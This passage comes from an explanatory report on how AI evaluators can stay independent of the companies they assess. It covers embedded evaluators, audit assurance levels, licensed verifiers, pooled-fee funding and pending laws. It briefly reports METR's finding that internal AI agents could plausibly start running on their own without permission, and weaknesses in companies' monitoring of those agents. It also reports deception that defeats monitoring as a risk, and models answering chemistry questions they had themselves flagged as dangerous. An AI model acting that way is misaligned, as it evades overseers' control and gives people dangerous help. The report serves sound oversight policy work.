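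If that $10 million was part of the $71 million METR announced in August, it made up about a seventh of the total. It is unclear whether such a donor would push METR to find more risk or less. Investors benefit when Anthropic looks safe, but charities like Coefficient Giving support evaluators because they think AI could be catastrophic, and repeated alarming findings give them a reason to keep donating. Either way, METR has good reason to publish the names of the donors behind intermediary funds. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to answer that donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that even if this is true, the public has to be able to see that evaluators are independent.

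### The price of being invited back

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access. Evaluators can disclose a job offer or a shareholding, but every embedded evaluator wants to be invited back, including those that take no money and have no friends at the company.

Suppose METR finds something ambiguous that would embarrass a company, and it can either describe the finding bluntly or leave it out as not quite certain. With invented numbers, suppose that being blunt raises the chance of losing next year's access from 5% to 25%, and that a year of access has a 30% chance of revealing a serious flaw that nobody else would catch. Being blunt then lowers the chance of catching such a flaw next year by 6 percentage points (0.20 × 0.30). An evaluator who cares only about public safety might decide that including one doubtful sentence does not justify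 that reduction.

The evaluator faces the same calculation with every ambiguous finding, and again the following year. Each omission may be defensible, but readers get a report that is milder than the evaluator's private opinion and cannot tell by how much. This can happen without the company threatening anyone or even knowing about the omissions.

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models and private information about how they used those models. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this had affected the pilot. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither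 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR said it stood by its conclusions despite this pressure, and they were unflattering to the companies. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission, but not to make this hard to stop. METR staff have also published separate accounts of security weaknesses they found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of their internal agents. The pressure therefore seems to have affected details and comparisons more than the main findings. METR was unusually candid about its compromises, and other evaluators may have made the same ones without disclosing them.

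Companies can also get milder reports by choosing which evaluators to keep, even if no evaluator softens their findings. Suppose a company takes in four evaluators, some blunter than others, and replaces the bluntest each year. After two years, only the two mildest of the original four remain, although each of them has been honest. The company could give a respectable reason for each replacement, such as a new research priority or a security concern.

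Newer agreements make this kind of pressure easier to see. In the pilot, a company could have left without the public knowing. Now METR can disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A company that has publicly promised to take in evaluators would also attract attention if it expelled a well-known one after a damaging report. A small evaluator has less protection because fewer people would notice its absence.

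These rights do not remove the incentive. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates with OpenAI over the second.

Embedded evaluation can still be worth having. In the earlier model, an honest outsider with weak tools had a 0.4 chance of finding a serious flaw (d) and a 0.98 chance of reporting it publicly (r). If working inside the company raised d to 0.9, r could fall to about 0.44 before the public learned of fewer serious flaws. METR's record gives no sign that its r is that low. The larger danger is that people will treat an embedded evaluator's approval like a bank examiner's, even though an AI company, unlike a bank, can send its evaluator away.

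## What arrangements could give an evaluator both independence and capacity?

An embedded evaluator may see a lot, but the AI company decides who comes in, what they see and whether they return. For an evaluator to have both independence and capacity, someone outside the company has to make at least some of those decisions, and someone has to check the evaluator's work. The table compares four designs. For the licensed verifier, it uses the fullest version, which Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026.

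| Design | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratory | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels it | The laboratory, within limits set by ministers and access agreements | The legislature |
| Public body with a private partner | The public body chooses its partner | Each partner bears its own costs | The developer | Both partners | The public body |
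| Professional auditor | The developer | The developer, except at the highest levels of assurance | The developer, by contract | The auditor, with confidential details removed | A proposed nonprofit overseer |
| Licensed verifier with pooled fees | An independent fund | Developers, through a compulsory fee | The developer, with an arbitrator to settle disputes | The verifier, in a standard public statement | The licensing body |

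### Matching the evaluator to the test

Different tests suit different evaluators. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues first identify who is able to create a given test, then look among them for whoever would work fastest and has a suitable degree of independence. They set out eight criteria, four about the risk and four about the method, although they give the number as nine in the abstract.

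The table applies them to two of the paper's examples. One tests whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The other uses only an ordinary customer's access to test whether a model helps with hacking. Thurnherr and colleagues rate both examples on skill, secrecy, access and scale of harm. The entries on urgency, cost and checking are inferences from how such tests work.

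| Criterion | Biological weapons test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, and partly inside government | Available inside and outside government |
| Secret information | May need classified knowledge | Mostly unclassified |
| Urgency | High, but few people are cleared to do the work | High, which favours whoever can start soonest |
| Importance of preventing the harm | Very high, so conflicts of interest matter more | High |
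| Access to the model | Deep, including its internal workings | Ordinary queries |
| Cost of creating the test | High | Low for simple tasks, high if it needs unpublished flaws |
| Skill in the method | High | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see it | Higher, because others can rerun it |
| Who should create it | A government institute | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |

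The weapons test requires both classified knowledge and access to the model, which is almost enough to decide who should run it. An AI company has the access but usually lacks the classified knowledge, and a university has neither. Many groups could build the hacking test, so a government can fund several and compare their results.

The prices EquiStamp quoted have since complicated the advice on hacking. At those prices, a test built on unpublished software flaws could cost more than $1 million, far more than a small grant. An intelligence agency that already knew of such flaws could build the test for less, but then the test would need classified knowledge as well.

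Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overestimating the need for security clearance. Much testing for biological risk can use unclassified tasks, such as asking a model to troubleshoot a laboratory method. They recommend that outside groups with public funding study whether that kind of help makes novices more capable, even though the research concerns the risk of biological weapons.

### A well-funded public laboratory

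The weapons test requires a laboratory with expert staff, classified knowledge and a legal right to see the model. None of the three main government evaluators has all of these. AISI has the staff, and the European Commission's AI Office has the legal right. An institute with AISI's skills and the Commission's powers would not need to keep a developer's goodwill.

Testing within government would still be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues note that salary caps make it hard for government bodies to compete with AI companies for staff. Thurnherr and colleagues add that a government that builds every test itself does little to help other evaluators develop, and that a budget cut could then halt all testing. They also expect public agencies to be slower than private groups to try new methods.

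Political control is harder to solve with money. Parliament or Congress could give the laboratory's director a fixed term and require the laboratory to publish every result, leaving out only dangerous details. That would make it harder for a minister to suppress a report, though a later legislature could repeal the rule. The public cannot check classified tests, but a second team with clearance, perhaps from an allied government, could repeat some of them.

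Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public laboratory also negotiate access to models on behalf of evaluators outside government. A developer that disliked a university group's findings would then have to take the matter up with the government instead of just closing the group's account.

### The NIST and Scale AI chemistry test

A public body that is short of staff can use a company's staff through a research agreement. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed one with Scale AI, which labels training data and builds tests for AI models. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but doesn't let it pay its partner, so the arrangement suits an agency with little money.

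Its first product was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a student might ask how to carry out a chemical process for a harmless reason, but the same process could make something dangerous.

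Chemists wrote the DualChem questions, PhD-level experts reviewed them, and CAISSI and other government specialists helped set the scope and categories (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale then tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 4 percentage points, so the best models' lead over the average is not just luck.

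Scale also tested people. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model's help and about 48% with it. These results are better evidence of danger than the models' own scores because they measure what people can do with a model's help.

The models often identified a question as potentially harmful but answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency". Not every answer was a failure, because a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to honest chemists, and the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts'.

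Scale's ties to developers matter because it kept the questions secret. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with the government, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carry no votes. But Wang is now Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta is a Scale customer, as Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reports.

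The chairman of the company that wrote the test therefore runs AI at a developer whose models could be evaluated with it. Scale's interim chief executive said in July 2025 that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). There is no sign that Meta saw the DualChem questions or influenced the results, but the government relies on Scale's internal controls to prevent either.

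Scale also has connections to developers other than Meta. Axios described it as labelling data for all the major AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, and 中财网's *Meta英伟达支持Scale AI 任命Spotify前CFO掌舵* (2026) reports that it wants to work more closely with leading AI labs. Scale could find a weakness in a model and then sell the developer training data to fix it. Kalkar and colleagues would bar licensed evaluators from selling such fixes to companies they evaluate, as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

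CAISSI could reduce its dependence on Scale by running the models itself, as NIST does in its AITE programme. It could also commission 100 extra questions from chemists with no ties to Scale. If one developer's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the new ones, that would suggest a leak. With only 100 new questions, though, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 percentage points.

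The larger risk is that the government never learns to build such tests itself. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should interpret the results and make the decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests "over and over again". An agency needs its own chemists and engineers to judge whether the next test is any good. NIST learned this after relying on the NSA's expertise for Dual_EC_DRBG.

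Other governments face the same temptation. In November 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Scale released a legal reasoning test with 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law (*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, Sehwag, 2026).

### Professional auditors

An audit, unlike a benchmark, checks whether a company's claims about safety and security are true. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can do this. They can rerun the company's tests, especially when a result fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon. They can also review how the company reasoned from its results to its decision to release the model.

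In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They called their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through queries and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need skilled prompting, and any deliberate concealment |
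| AAL-2 | Several months | Key systems in more depth, safety records, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs, and problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

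They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible at the time. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and staff interviews, but examined one claim about the speed of research, not the company's safety as a whole.

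The breadth of an audit matters because a true finding about one product can mislead people about the company. An auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot has strong safeguards, but the company may also have built a version with fewer safeguards for one large customer, and an experimental model that its staff use with access to internal systems. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "portfolio blindness".

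A developer may also replace a model before a long audit of it is finished. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose limiting audits to slow-changing matters, such as security and management, and conducting them once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track daily changes.

The proposal is weaker on independence at the levels that are practical now. AAL-1 requires auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and asks auditors not to depend too heavily on one client. Only AAL-3 and higher require the audit's funding to come from outside the company under audit.

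Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be supervised by a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from a bigger market for audits, though some of the safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

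AI companies are more willing to accept outside assessment than to give up control of it. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, describes developers as choosing the timing and depth of assessment most likely to teach assessors something useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an audit if they find something worrying. This difference affects d, the chance of finding a serious flaw, because a company that decides how deeply an auditor may look can keep d low without altering the auditor's report.

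### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private evaluator that holds a government licence or similar official approval. The licence is meant to show clients which evaluators are able to do the work. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, said in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell this now.

The Great American AI Act, which circulated as a draft in June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. According to Transformer, developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Developers would still seem to choose their own auditors, and a licence does not remove the conflict of interest this creates. The credit rating agencies that gave risky mortgage securities top ratings before 2008 also had government approval,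 and banks could switch between them.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because an evaluator that might have to pay for every disaster involving a model it had passed would probably refuse the work. But this rule would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits, so only the licensing body could punish them.

If CAISSI held that power, whoever controlled CAISSI could pressure every licensed evaluator. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings about a favoured company could delay the evaluator's licence or refuse to renew it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also say the body should not carry out evaluations itself, because it would then be supervising its competitors.

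Kalkar and colleagues worry mainly that licensing is moving faster than the institutions it depends on. Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators as competent. There is also no settled way to establish that a test measures what it is meant to, so a licensed evaluator could follow a bad method perfectly. They propose mixing practice cases into evaluators' real work without telling them which are which, as some forensic laboratories do. Licences would cover particular fields, so someone licensed to evaluate classroom software could not use that licence to assess hacking.

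They also object that current bills focus on catastrophes and the largest developers, although most organisations use AI rather than develop it. A hospital, for example, needs to know how a model performs with its own patients and staff. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, a company that helps businesses evaluate AI, and a wider remit could bring it customers. The objection is still sound, because a model that passes a test for biological weapons risks may give bad medical advice.

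Even a good evaluation may achieve little if the threshold for action is too high. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An IVO could report many serious flaws below that threshold without prompting the government to act.

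### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from developers by putting a fund between the two. It would work like this:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance, with larger fees for companies that need more testing.
2. Licensed evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that names the version of the model, the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
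3. A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary skill or security, then compares the rest on cost and past quality. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
4. The developer can object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
5. The fund pays as the evaluator completes each stage, whatever it finds. Part of the money pays for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator can veto.

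American companies already pay for some of their own oversight in this way. Public companies must fund the PCAOB, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Voluntary funding is a weaker arrangement. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

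The cost would be manageable. Suppose ten developers each needed two AAL-2 audits a year, at $1 million per audit. The fund would need $20 million a year for the audits, plus perhaps $5 million for repeat tests and administration. The $25 million total is two and a half times CAISSI's regular budget, but it averages only $2.5 million per developer.

Suppose four of five qualified evaluators report 95% of the serious flaws they find, and the fifth reports only half. A developer looking for an easy pass would hire the fifth every time, so r would be 0.5. If the fund rotated the work evenly, the average r would be 0.86. The four stricter evaluators would also have no reason to become lenient to win business. The pollution audits in Gujarat improved under a package that included random assignment and a central pool.

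Assignment does not change d, however. If poor access keeps d at 0.4, assignment raises the share of serious flaws that the public learns about only from 20% to 34%. If evaluators have enough access to raise d to 0.9, assignment raises that share from 45% to 77%. With these made-up figures, better access alone would help more than assignment alone, and the two together would help far more than either.

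Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an arbitrator with the power to order a developer to hand over evidence. They would also let an evaluator state publicly that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. But an arbitrator can only order a company to disclose records that somebody suspects exist, and at AAL-2, auditors could still miss an entire training run.

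Scarce expertise would also limit the fund. If only two organisations could assess a certain biological risk, a developer could in effect choose its evaluator by getting the other disqualified. Kalkar and colleagues also cite concerns that evaluators and company staff share ideas about which risks matter. Rotating work among evaluators who think alike protects against favouritism, but they could all still miss the same risks.

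The fund would prevent a single company from punishing an evaluator, but developers would still all want low fees and easy tests, and they could lobby whoever approved the fund's budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's management, publishing an independent audit of its accounts each year, and having its administrator pay evaluators without seeing their findings.

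### Laws, pilots and proposals

No American law yet combines required evaluation, licensed evaluators and a pooled fund. The main measures that Kalkar and colleagues list had the following status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for official designation as IVOs |
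| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Would require audits twice a year by IVOs licensed by CAISI |

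California has created an official status for evaluators but does not require any developer to use them. Illinois requires audits but names no body to approve the auditors, who only have to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. How independent these auditors are will depend largely on whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as financially independent.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, because verification can support their defence in a civil lawsuit. This could bring in companies that would otherwise avoid evaluation, but it also makes passing more valuable, which gives companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator if they can choose.

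Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no suitable evaluator. In that case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

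The exception for a failed search is reasonable when so few people can do the work. But under the Code, the developer runs the search, sets the terms and chooses the evaluator. If it offers little time, shallow access and strict limits on publication, it may attract no good evaluators. The AI Act itself provides a stronger safeguard by letting the Commission appoint its own experts.

The other arrangements are pilots or proposals. DualChem is a working partnership, but it has produced only one published test. Companies have tried audits at roughly AAL-1, and the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are trying deeper access under agreements that the companies can end. The pooled fund for AI is only a proposal. Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028, and a developer that releases a model every two months will have released at least six more by then.
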